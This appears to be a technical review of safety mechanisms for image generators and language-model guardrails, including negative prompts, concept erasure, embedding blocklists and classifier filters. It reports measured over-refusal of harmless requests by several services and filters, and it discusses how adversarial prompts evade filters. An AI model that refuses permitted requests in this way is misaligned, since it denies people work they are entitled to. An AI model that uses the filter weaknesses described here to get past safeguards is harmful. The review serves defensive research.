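An operator could put a list of forbidden content in the negative prompt, but users would then lose that slot for their own purposes. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, avoided this by adding a third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, for a fixed safety text. The text lists 20 things to avoid, including "violence", "blood" and "weapons", and contains no negation. With $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt, the new formula is

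$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each coordinate of the prediction. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the safety text's by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a limit of 1. (The printed equation takes the larger of 1 and this value, but the paper's text describes a cap.) The safety term can start after several warm-up steps to preserve the picture's layout, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that persist from step to step.

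The team tested four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images for each of 4,703 prompts written by real users. Two classifiers flagged inappropriate images. The team measured image quality on ordinary COCO captions using FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs (lower is better).

| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39% | 14.43 |
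| Safety text as an ordinary negative prompt | 18% | not reported |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The classifiers flagged 9% of images at the maximum setting, but the true rate may be lower because they wrongly flag harmless images at about the same rate. The abstract reports no adverse effect on image quality, but FID rose by 30%, which indicates lower quality. People still judged the protected images at least as good as the originals in about 63% of comparisons.

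The maximum setting has no warm-up and a threshold high enough to include nearly every coordinate. If $\mu$ is 1 everywhere and the momentum term is left out, the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_S)$. This differs from the formula for a negative prompt only in starting from the empty prompt. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the two often behave similarly, but the negative prompt left twice as many inappropriate images. The different starting point may be part of the reason.

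Safe Latent Diffusion is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. On six sets of prompts designed to produce nudity despite safety measures, *Concept Removal Guidance* found unsafe content in 68% to 96% of images with Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, and in 66% to 95% without protection.

### Descriptions that combine several things

The safety text lists separate concepts, but an operator may want to exclude only a combination, such as "a child holding a knife". If the encoding doesn't clearly represent who holds what, guidance may suppress children and knives separately. This is an inference from how text encoders and the guidance formula work.

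In a simplified example, a prediction has three coordinates, which represent a child, a knife and the act of holding. The negative prompt "a child holding a knife" is (1, 1, 0.2), with a low third value because the encoding barely records the relation. The ordinary prompt "a child watching a cook slice bread" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the empty prompt is (0, 0, 0). At a guidance scale of 3, the result is (2.4, 1.8, 0) without the negative prompt and (0.4, −0.2, −0.4) with it. The negative prompt makes the child much fainter and removes the bread knife, although the user asked for a harmless scene.

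A better encoder would not necessarily solve this. Raising the third value of the negative prompt to 1 changes the result to (0.4, −0.2, −2), which pushes harder against holding but suppresses the child and knife as much as before. Every picture of a child holding a knife contains a child, so a prediction for that description will favour children however well the encoder represents the relation.

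*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test using pairs of concepts that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder, which together suggest drug use. For ten pairs, an automated classifier classified images that the generator SDXL produced with and without a negative prompt.

| Measure | SDXL | With a negative prompt |
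|---|---|---|
| Harmful combination avoided | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Both concepts of the pair drawn | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| No harm, among images with both concepts | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Both concepts drawn, unrelated pairs | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| Concept drawn when requested alone | 95.9% | 94.5% |

The negative prompt rarely made a picture harmless while keeping both concepts in it. Most of its benefit came from pictures that lacked at least one of the two. It also made the generator worse at drawing unrelated pairs, so it damaged combinations in general. But the generator could still draw each concept alone almost as well as before. This counts against the simplest version of the inference, in which children and knives would each disappear from every picture. The result depends on the wording of the negative prompt, since "drug use" tests something different from "a syringe with white powder".

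Binding errors occur in related methods that edit the text's encoding. In *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), one such method removed the car from "a yellow car and a green tree" but made the tree yellow.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban and colleagues studied the timing of negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, which they ran for 30 steps. They measured how strongly each word's attention map responded to the image. Attention for the word "glasses" settled on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

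The delay occurs because the model computes the two predictions separately from the same noisy image. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so the model has no face to put the glasses on until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Across ten pairs of prompts, the relative strength of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off at about step 10. The team suggests that the negative prompt then predicts the object in the same place as the ordinary prompt, and that the subtraction cancels it.

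Used only at the start, a negative prompt can have the opposite effect. In one example, the generator drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but did draw them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps. Ban and colleagues explain this as follows:

1. Early in the process, the background is still nearly uniform. Subtracting the shape of an object from it leaves a visible pattern, much as adding the shape would.
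2. The model recognises the pattern, so its prediction for the ordinary prompt begins to favour the object.
3. As long as the negative prompt remains, it cancels this tendency.
4. When the negative prompt stops, the tendency persists, because each prediction closely resembles the one before it (a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%), and the object appears.

Measurements on only five pairs of prompts confirmed the second step in the chain, so the evidence for the whole chain is thin. It still gives a practical reason not to switch off a negative prompt after the first few denoising steps.

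Starting the negative prompt a few steps late limits the damage to the rest of the picture. The team took captions from six datasets, had GPT-4V identify an object in each generated image, and then generated the image again with that object as the negative prompt. Applying the negative prompt at every step removed the object in 63.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% when it was applied only from step 5 to step 15. (The table's caption swaps these figures, but the ratios in the same table fit only this reading.) The image made with fewer negative-prompt steps was closer to the original 82.8% of the time. A user who wants to tidy up a picture might accept this trade-off, but a safety system would lose about one in seven of its successful removals.

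### When the two prompts produce similar predictions

A negative prompt is weakest when the ordinary prompt asks for the same thing. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, show this by rearranging the standard formula:

$$\hat\epsilon-\epsilon_n=s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$$

The left side is how far the final prediction lies from the unwanted one. It shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two prompts' predictions, and if they coincide, the formula returns the prediction for the unwanted concept. Starting from the empty prompt instead gives

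$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$$

With the earlier numbers, suppose an ordinary prompt for an armoury has a weapons value of 0.98, close to the 1.0 for the negative prompt "weapons". The standard formula gives 1.0 + 3 × (−0.02) = 0.94, so the picture is still full of weapons. The new formula gives 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04, about the level the model would draw without any prompt, so the picture is safe but no longer shows what the user asked for.

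An encoder that loses binding could cause the same problem with a harmless prompt. A strict bag-of-words encoder would lead to the same prediction for "a black jacket under a blue sky" and "a blue jacket under a black sky". If one were the prompt and the other the negative prompt, neither formula could separate them. Real generators keep more information, so the problem should be milder in practice.

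### Adjusting the strength at each step

The standard formula subtracts with the same strength throughout, even when the picture shows no sign of the unwanted concept. A short calculation shows what the strength should be. Let $q$ be the probability that the unfinished image shows the concept. Steering towards images without it means raising $\log(1-q)$, and

$$\nabla\log(1-q)=-\frac{q}{1-q}\,\nabla\log q$$

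A negative prompt already approximates the right direction, but its weight should be $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the concept is present. The weight is about 0.01 when $q$ is 1%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a method that uses a weight of this kind and estimates $q$ as the image develops.

The weight is very sensitive when $q$ is high, as it jumps from 9 to 99 between 90% and 99%, so a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the correction. *Concept Removal Guidance* replaces the probability with a score that doesn't have this problem:

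1. At each step, predict the noise for the user's prompt, the empty prompt and the unwanted concept.
2. Compute $\lVert\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n\rVert^2$. This is high when the user's prompt takes the image away from a generic picture and close to the unwanted concept. Combine it with the values from earlier steps.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, leave the prediction unchanged.
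4. Otherwise, find the smallest multiple of $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$ that would bring the score down to the threshold, and subtract somewhat more than that.

For "a knight in a hall", with a weapons value of 0.4, the calculation in step 2 gives 0.3² − 0.6² = −0.27. For a picture of an armoury, with a value of 0.9, it gives 0.8² − 0.1² = 0.63. With a threshold of 0, the method would correct only the armoury picture.

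The team tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts designed to produce violent images and the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded". FID here compares the protected and unprotected models' images for harmless prompts, so a lower value means the protection changed them less.

| Method | Violent images, three tests | FID, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96–99% | – |
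| Fixed strength | 63–76% | 50.76 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 35–40% | 56.08 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 25–30% | 37.63 |

The fixed-strength method in this comparison subtracts $\lambda(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$ from the ordinary prediction, with a constant $\lambda$. This is similar but not identical to the usual negative prompt, so users of standard software may see different rates.

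On newer generators, the new method still suppressed unsafe content better than fixed strength did, but it no longer preserved images better. In nudity tests with Stable Diffusion 3, the unsafe rate was 9% to 20% at fixed strength and 2% to 9% with the new method, while FID was almost the same (35.83 and 35.46). FID was also almost the same on SDXL (44.81 and 44.77).

The measured side effects also depend on who judges them. When the team suppressed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising four other painters' styles fell from 90% to 74% with the fixed-strength method and to 78% with the new one. Thirty human participants, however, recognised the other styles slightly better after either method than before. They identified Van Gogh's style in 84% of images before suppression, 38% with the fixed-strength method and 26% with the new one.

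*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that older methods use one unsafe text for too many purposes. They use it to specify what to avoid, detect the problem, determine the correction and set how long to apply it. This works poorly when the harmful and harmless parts of a picture overlap, as they would with the child and the knife.

The proposed method adds to existing safeguards by comparing the direction that would suppress unsafe content with the direction that preserves the user's prompt. A large positive cosine between them means suppression would also damage the prompt. At each step, the method applies a direct correction, applies a gentler one that protects the prompt, or adds nothing to the original safeguard's correction.

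Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of unsafe images in three nudity tests from 48.1% to 8.9%, from 62.9% to 6.0% and from 88.1% to 16.9%. FID improved from 36.47 to 32.68, which is still worse than the 25.04 measured without any safeguard. A CLIP-based score for how well images match their prompts fell slightly, from 29.28 to 28.65.

The gains were much smaller on a test of seven broader categories. The average rate of inappropriate images was 22.3% without protection, 17.0% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 13.1% with the addition. For violence, the rates were 27.4%, 21.7% and 19.0%. One reason may be that the method still relies on the prediction for the safety text to detect danger. If that prediction doesn't distinguish a child holding a knife from a child near a cook, choosing the correction more carefully won't separate the two cases.

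Safe Latent Diffusion's results vary greatly between papers. On one family of nudity prompts, its unsafe rate was 48% in this study and, depending on the setting, 69% to 96% in *Concept Removal Guidance*. Comparisons within a paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Guidance on a model that has already forgotten the concept

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that guidance and concept erasure can work badly together, in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They added Safe Latent Diffusion, at its medium setting, to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different degrees of erasure.

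The safety term is proportional to $\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing$, the difference that the safety text makes to the prediction. Erasure trains the model not to respond to words such as "nudity", so this difference becomes small and there is little to subtract. But the model can still produce the content in response to other inputs. The team therefore replaced the safety text with an embedding fitted to a set of harmful images, because the erased model still responds to that embedding.

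| Test | Erasure | Blocked by erasure alone | With safety text | With fitted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Moderate | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% |
| Nudity | Weak | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% |
| Violence | Strong | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| Violence | Moderate | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Violence | Weak | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

The title overstates the result, because the safety text still helped considerably against violence when erasure was moderate or weak. Violence takes many forms, so erasure may have left the model responsive to some of the words in the safety text. The fitted embedding worked better in every row, but it changed the pictures more. In the moderate nudity case, similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.74 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. Unlike a written description, the fitted embedding also requires a collection of harmful images.

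A negative prompt can fail even when the text encoder represents the concept well, because guidance works only if the image model also responds to that representation.

### Fast models without guidance

Guidance requires two predictions at every step, which roughly doubles the running time. Developers therefore train faster versions that need only a few steps and one prediction per step. *VSF* (2025) lists FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo among the models that usually run without guidance.

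Switching guidance off removes the negative prompt from the calculation. At a guidance scale of 1, the standard formula becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_n+(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)=\epsilon_p$$

*Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes the formula as $\epsilon_p+\phi(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$, which leaves only $\epsilon_p$ when $\phi$ is zero. Software could still show a negative prompt box at that setting, but text entered there would do nothing.

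Some fast models have a guidance setting. According to *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), Black Forest Labs and Stability AI have released versions that take the guidance scale as an extra input. Such a model learns to imitate in one pass the result that guidance would normally need two passes to produce. The user can change the guidance strength but can't add a negative prompt, because the single pass accepts only one text.

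Turning ordinary guidance back on may not help. *VSF* warns that with too few steps, the picture can mix features from both prompts. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) points out that a one-step model has no later steps in which to correct an error, and its method moves the subtraction into the attention layers. *Normalized Attention Guidance* also works in those layers, and *VSF* reverses the sign of the values that attention computes from the negative prompt. These methods make negative prompts possible in fast models, but an operator has to add them.

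An operator who relies on a negative prompt for safety could therefore lose that protection by switching to a faster version of the same generator. Users who want to exclude something would have to write the negation in the ordinary prompt, and the generators in T2I-NSI handled such negation poorly.

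## Blocklists that compare embeddings with forbidden concepts

A filter that checks the prompt before generation or the image afterwards works with any generator, including fast models that run without guidance. The simplest kind checks the prompt against a list of forbidden words. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA uses as the first check in the guardrail for its Cosmos video generators. It reduces each word in the prompt to its dictionary form, so that "knives" becomes "knife", and rejects the whole prompt if any word matches a fixed list.

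A word list ignores context. If "knife" were on the list, the software would block "a knife attack", "a kitchen with no knives" and "a nurse treating a knife wound", but allow "a stabbing". NVIDIA therefore adds a language model that classifies prompts by type of harm. This model could block "a stabbing", but it can't make the software allow "a kitchen with no knives", because a prompt has to pass both checks.

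An embedding blocklist compares meanings instead of words, so it can match "a stabbing" with "knife attack". It may also block a harmless prompt about a kitchen knife, depending on what raises its similarity score.

### Latent Guard

Comparing pooled embeddings directly works poorly. When Liu and colleagues scored prompts by their CLIP similarity to forbidden concepts, the AUC was only 70%, even though the harmful prompts named the concepts outright. The other words in a prompt also shape its embedding, which weakens the influence of the forbidden one. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer to pick out the relevant words:

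1. The generator's own text encoder, which stays unchanged, turns the prompt into token embeddings $z_p$. The operator has already encoded each forbidden concept in the same way, as $z_c$.
2. The trained layer uses the concept as a query on the prompt's tokens. With $Q=z_cW_Q$, $K=z_pW_K$ and $V=z_pW_V$, it computes

$$h_{p,c}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V\,W_O$$

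The full layer does this 16 times in parallel and combines the results. The same prompt therefore gets a different embedding for each concept.
3. The software computes the cosine between $h_{p,c}$ and an embedding of the concept alone.
4. If the cosine for any concept is above a fixed threshold, the software blocks the prompt.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the concept. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training moves each concept closer to the prompts written for it and away from the harmless rewrites and all other prompts. It takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

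The team tested the filter on 145 concepts that were absent from training. The harmful prompts named the concept in one test, used a synonym in another, and in a third contained a string optimised to have nearly the same encoding. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would get 50% right.

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
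| CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model (7 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard was nearly as good as the word list when the concept's name appeared in the prompt, and far better when it didn't. It took about 1 millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model, which was small even by 2024 standards.

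These results are weak evidence of how well a filter handles harmless mentions, because the test counts a prompt as harmful if the language model wrote it around a listed concept. One such prompt describes a police officer firing pepper balls to disperse a crowd (for the concept "shoot"), and another describes a woman clutching an empty bottle (for "alcoholic"). A filter that detected every mention and ignored context would score almost perfectly.

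The harmless training prompts leave the concept out rather than negate it, so the layer has little chance to learn that "nobody gets murdered" is harmless. The training data clearly matters, since the AUC for synonyms of the training concepts fell from 91% to 61% without the harmless rewrites. Adding negated prompts as harmless examples might help, but the harmful examples would need negations too, or the layer could learn to pass any prompt that contains "no".

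Latent Guard was less accurate on prompts from other sources. It correctly classified 79.4% of a public collection called Unsafe Diffusion, with a threshold tuned on that collection. After the filter removed the images for blocked prompts, two image classifiers flagged 2.9% of the results, compared with 31.5% after the word list. Since few harmful images got through, many of the filter's errors were probably harmless prompts that it blocked.

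Latent Guard's accuracy also depends on the length of its concept list, and using half the concepts lowered it to 60.0% on Unsafe Diffusion. Instead of using a list, *InGuard* (2026) trains a small classifier on the prompt embeddings of current generators, including FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image, to grade sexual content, gore and intellectual property risks. Such a classifier can use parts of the embedding that barely affect cosine similarity. But it generally needs new examples to cover a new concept, whereas Latent Guard's operator can add one by typing its name.

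### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

A filter can also compare the finished image with forbidden concepts. The public code of Hugging Face's *safety checker* for Stable Diffusion does this in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a pooled embedding.
2. The software computes its cosine with 20 stored concept embeddings, 3 of them marked for "special care".
3. It subtracts a separate threshold from each cosine. If the result for a special-care concept is above zero, the software adds 0.01 to every score it computes after that.
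4. If the result for any of the other 17 concepts is above zero, it replaces the image with a black one.

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.195 with a concept whose threshold is 0.200. The difference is −0.005, so the image passes. Exceeding the threshold for a special-care concept doesn't block an image by itself, but it adds 0.01 to this difference. The same image would then score +0.005, and the user would get a black square.

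natolambert explains in *Add safety module functionality to readme* that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers also set the thresholds by hand.

Negation in the prompt can't mislead this checker directly, because the checker never processes the prompt. If the generator drew something the prompt excluded, the checker could black out the picture, but the detection would be correct.

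Its accuracy is nevertheless poor. Schramowski and colleagues decided against using it to evaluate Safe Latent Diffusion because of its "high false positive rate". In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), it correctly classified 80.2% of 1,992 images that two people had labelled. A checker that never flagged anything would have scored 85.2%, because 1,697 of the images were safe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), it agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 images, compared with 89.2% for a commercial moderation service. Part of the disagreement may come from images that people considered unsafe for reasons outside the checker's list.

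NVIDIA's Cosmos guardrail also uses image embeddings, but passes them to a trained classifier instead of comparing them with concepts. The guardrail checks every frame and blocks the whole video if it flags any of them.

### When the score tracks mentions

A hypothetical encoder shows what happens if a prompt filter's score depends only on which things a text mentions. The encoder gives each content word its own coordinate, set to 1 if the word occurs, and ignores words such as "no" and "against". "A knife attack" then has two nonzero coordinates, so its cosine with "knife" is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

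| Prompt | Harmful? | Cosine with "knife" | Cosine with "knife attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A knife attack" | Yes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "A man attacking commuters with a knife at a station" | Yes | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| "A kitchen with no knives" | No | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "A nurse treating a knife wound" | No | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| "A poster against knife attacks" | No | 0.58 | 0.82 |

With "knife" on the list, the attack prompt and the kitchen prompt both score 0.71, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 0.6 blocks both but lets through the prompt about the attack at the station, because its longer description lowers its similarity to "knife". A threshold of 0.4 blocks all five prompts.

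A more specific entry helps. With "knife attack" on the list, a threshold of 0.6 blocks both attacks and lets through the kitchen and the nurse. It also blocks the poster, which mentions a knife attack to oppose one.

Latent Guard's trained layer addresses the dilution because it can give most of the weight to the word "knife", however long the prompt is. If it gave all the weight to that word, every prompt in the table would score about the same for "knife". A layer that is better at finding mentions of a concept could therefore block more harmless prompts.

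Real encoders aren't strict bags of words, so the kitchen and attack prompts would get different scores. But the filter would separate them reliably only if that difference were larger than the ordinary variation in scores between prompts.

### Over-blocking of harmless requests

Some filters block many harmless requests, but the rates vary widely. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that commercial services let through 96% to nearly 100% of ordinary image captions. GuardT2I, an open-source prompt filter, let through only 27% of the captions in one collection and 52% in another.

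Harmless requests that look harmful are a harder test. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 of them, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. A language model wrote the prompts and removed any that seemed truly harmful. When people checked 100 prompts per category, they agreed that at least 92% of those classed as harmless were harmless.

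The team ran 1,800 of the prompts through five image-generation services. For harmless prompts about the privacy of individuals, the refusal rates were:

| System | Refused |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 88.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 36.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 14.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 0.0% |

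DALL-E 3 refused 88.0% of these prompts through ChatGPT but 7.5% in another product, so most of the refusals through ChatGPT must come from the software around the image model. Across systems and categories, higher rates of safe responses to harmful prompts went with higher rates of refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

These rates are higher than ordinary users would encounter because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. Rewriting a prompt before submitting it reduced refusals but often changed its meaning.

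None of these tests shows how much over-blocking comes from embeddings that mishandle negation. The services don't disclose all their filters, and a word list or an overcautious language model could refuse the same prompts. Researchers have measured how poorly CLIP handles negation and found that one deployed similarity gate approved reversed instructions. But for a blocklist like Latent Guard, it is still an inference that the encoder's weakness causes wrongly blocked prompts. A direct test would run pairs such as "a kitchen with a knife on the table" and "a kitchen with no knife on the table" through the filter and compare the scores.

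Such a test would also have to include the generator, because a filter that blocks "a beach scene with no nudity" may be right to do so. Generators often draw what a prompt excludes, and Latent Guard shares its encoder with the generator it protects. If the "no" barely affects the encoding, the picture may contain nudity, which blocking the prompt would have prevented.

### Harm in the relation between permitted concepts

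A blocklist can also miss a picture in which everything is permitted and only the relation between the things is harmful. Latent Guard and the Stable Diffusion checker score each listed concept separately and block if any score is too high, so they may have no entry that matches the harmful relation. An audit by Zhang and colleagues found that existing filters miss many images whose harm comes only from a combination of individually permitted concepts.

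Adding combinations of concepts to the list is impractical because a thousand concepts form about 500,000 pairs, and the same pair can be harmless in one relation and harmful in another. An entry for a harmful relation would work only if the encoder represented who does what to whom. Otherwise the filter would block every prompt that mentions both concepts, much as the entry for "knife attack" blocked the poster.

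The audit measured the harm that the filter missed, but it didn't show that the encoder's weak attribute binding was the cause. Even with a perfect encoder, a filter would miss the same images if its list contained only single concepts.

### Retrieval-based rejection

A filter can use a collection of example texts instead of a list of concepts. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) adds fake harmful documents to the database that a chatbot searches before it answers. These documents only need to resemble harmful requests and don't have to contain real instructions. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, and rejects the question if enough of them are fakes or if a fake ranks high enough.

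Ranking harmful and harmless documents together by their similarity to a question is less likely to block harmless questions than a fixed threshold is, because a harmless document can rank above the harmful ones. For example, a question about treating knife wounds could be closer to a first-aid manual than to a fake document about stabbing someone. An operator can also correct a repeated error by adding a suitable harmless document.

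Buonocore and Parimbelli compared the method with two language models on questions from HarmfulQA, a set that covers ten academic subjects:

| Method | Unsafe questions blocked | Safe questions let through | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based rejection | 88.8% | 73.0% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% | 75% |
| Retrieval, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% | 81% |

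The retrieval method blocked more unsafe questions than Claude but also more safe ones, and their averages were the same. It seems to be stricter without being better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. Running both in sequence barely changed the average, because a question was blocked if either method rejected it.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The team wrote fake documents for each of the benchmark's 98 subtopics and chose the rejection rule after looking at the test results. Questions about harms that the documents don't cover would be harder to catch. The team didn't measure how much delay the method adds, though it adds little work to a chatbot that already searches a database.

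### Language-model classifiers

A language model can process the whole request, so it can in principle distinguish a nurse from an attacker. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tests a classifier on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of them.

Other language models do much worse. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested many text filters on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (PHTest) and on harmful requests (SAGE). The scores are F1, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect filter. The team works for a company that sells guardrails, so this selection leaves out the company's products.

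| Filter | Harmless look-alikes | Harmful requests | Average delay on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.26 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.97 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 1.54 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written reasoning | 0.857 | 0.986 | 7.88 s |

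If every prompt in a set is harmless, a filter that lets through a share $a$ of them gets an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$. Claude's F1 of 0.857 therefore means it blocked about 25% of the look-alikes, and GPT-4o's 0.975 means it blocked about 5%. Azure's perfect score is weak evidence that it can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, since Azure also missed nearly all the harmful requests in SAGE. Asking Claude to reason in writing helped it catch harmful requests, but Claude then took almost eight seconds and blocked slightly more harmless ones than it did with a simple instruction.

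Newer models have removed much of the delay. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber chose a filter for its customer-facing assistants. The fastest option was to compare the embeddings of requests with those of stored examples, but Uber rated its accuracy low and expected the examples to need constant maintenance. The paper gives no error rates for this method. Uber chose a language model, Qwen3-30B, which takes a median of 95 milliseconds. In Uber's tests, it approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, but also 15% of adversarial ones. Latent Guard is still about a hundred times faster, but a user who waits several seconds for an image would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second.

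Uber's tests also show that a blocklist can fail without any fault in the embeddings. When the same language model classified the requests, it was 71.2% accurate with a written list of forbidden requests and 95.9% accurate with a refined list of permitted ones. The blocklist caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the assistant's purpose, because nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't do. A list of permitted requests suits a travel or banking assistant, but it would be much harder to write for a general image generator, whose users may ask for almost any harmless picture.

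Language-model classifiers may also rely on individual words more than their design requires. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on sentences from the web and compared their verdicts with a list of sexual words. Agreement with the list was about 0.50 for two of the models and 0.25 for Llama Guard (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some agreement is expected, since sentences with sexual words are often about sex. But two human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the classifiers flagged in a sample of 500. The sample deliberately included many cases where the automated systems disagreed, so the overall error rate is probably lower.

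### Blocked topics defined by negation

Amazon Bedrock lets customers define up to 30 forbidden topics in ordinary language. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells them not to define "negative topics or exceptions", such as "All contents except medical information". It recommends a clear description of the unwanted subject, with up to five sample phrases.

Bedrock's documentation doesn't give a reason for the rule or explain how the service compares a request with a topic, so the rule isn't evidence that Bedrock uses embeddings or that its model mishandles negation. The rule is still sound for any filter that scores similarity to a description. A customer who wants to block talk of weapons but allow museum exhibits has to define the topic as weapons and handle the exception elsewhere, such as in the application's code.

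## Removing a described concept from embeddings or model weights

A filter blocks some requests or images without changing the generator. A developer can instead edit the prompt's embedding before it reaches the generator, or edit the generator's weights. Both kinds of edit rely on the text encoding to identify the unwanted concept, so an error in that encoding can leave part of the concept in place or remove something harmless along with it.

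### Editing the prompt's embedding

SAFREE edits each prompt's embedding without training any network:

1. The software encodes a list of unsafe phrases with the generator's own text encoder. All the weighted sums of their vectors together form a subspace.
2. It masks the prompt's tokens to find those that bring the prompt close to this subspace.
3. It removes the part of those tokens' embeddings that lies in the subspace.

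If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the core of the third step is

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

In a simplified example, three coordinates represent a wound, an attack and medical care. The unsafe phrase "stabbing" has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). In "a nurse treating a knife wound", the token "wound" has the embedding (1, 0, 1). Removing the unsafe direction by projection changes this to (0.36, −0.48, 1). The wound coordinate falls by almost two thirds, although the prompt describes no attack.

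Misread negation should do less damage in concept removal than in a blocklist. If SAFREE mistakes "a beach scene with no nudity" for a request for nudity and removes that concept, the user still gets the intended picture. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, question the separate assumption that all unsafe content shares one subspace.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, add one fixed vector to every prompt. They first tried the difference between the embeddings of "a person wearing clothes" and "a person". It affected nudity but also changed much else in the picture, so they learned the vector $d$ from the generator's own predictions:

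1. Start from a text that requests unsafe content, such as "an image of nudity", and name a target concept $c_o$, such as "nude".
2. At each denoising step, have the unchanged generator compute a prediction that steers away from the target:

$$\psi=\epsilon(z,\varnothing)-w\,\big[\epsilon(z,c_o)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

3. Adjust $d$ so that the generator's prediction from the text's embedding plus $d$ moves closer to $\psi$.
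4. In use, add $\beta d$ to every prompt's embedding, where $\beta$ sets the strength.

Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding has 77 positions with 768 coordinates each. Learning all 59,136 numbers independently often distorted the images, so the team built $d$ as the product of a column of 77 numbers and a row of 768. Every token's embedding therefore moves along the same line, by an amount that depends only on its position in the prompt.

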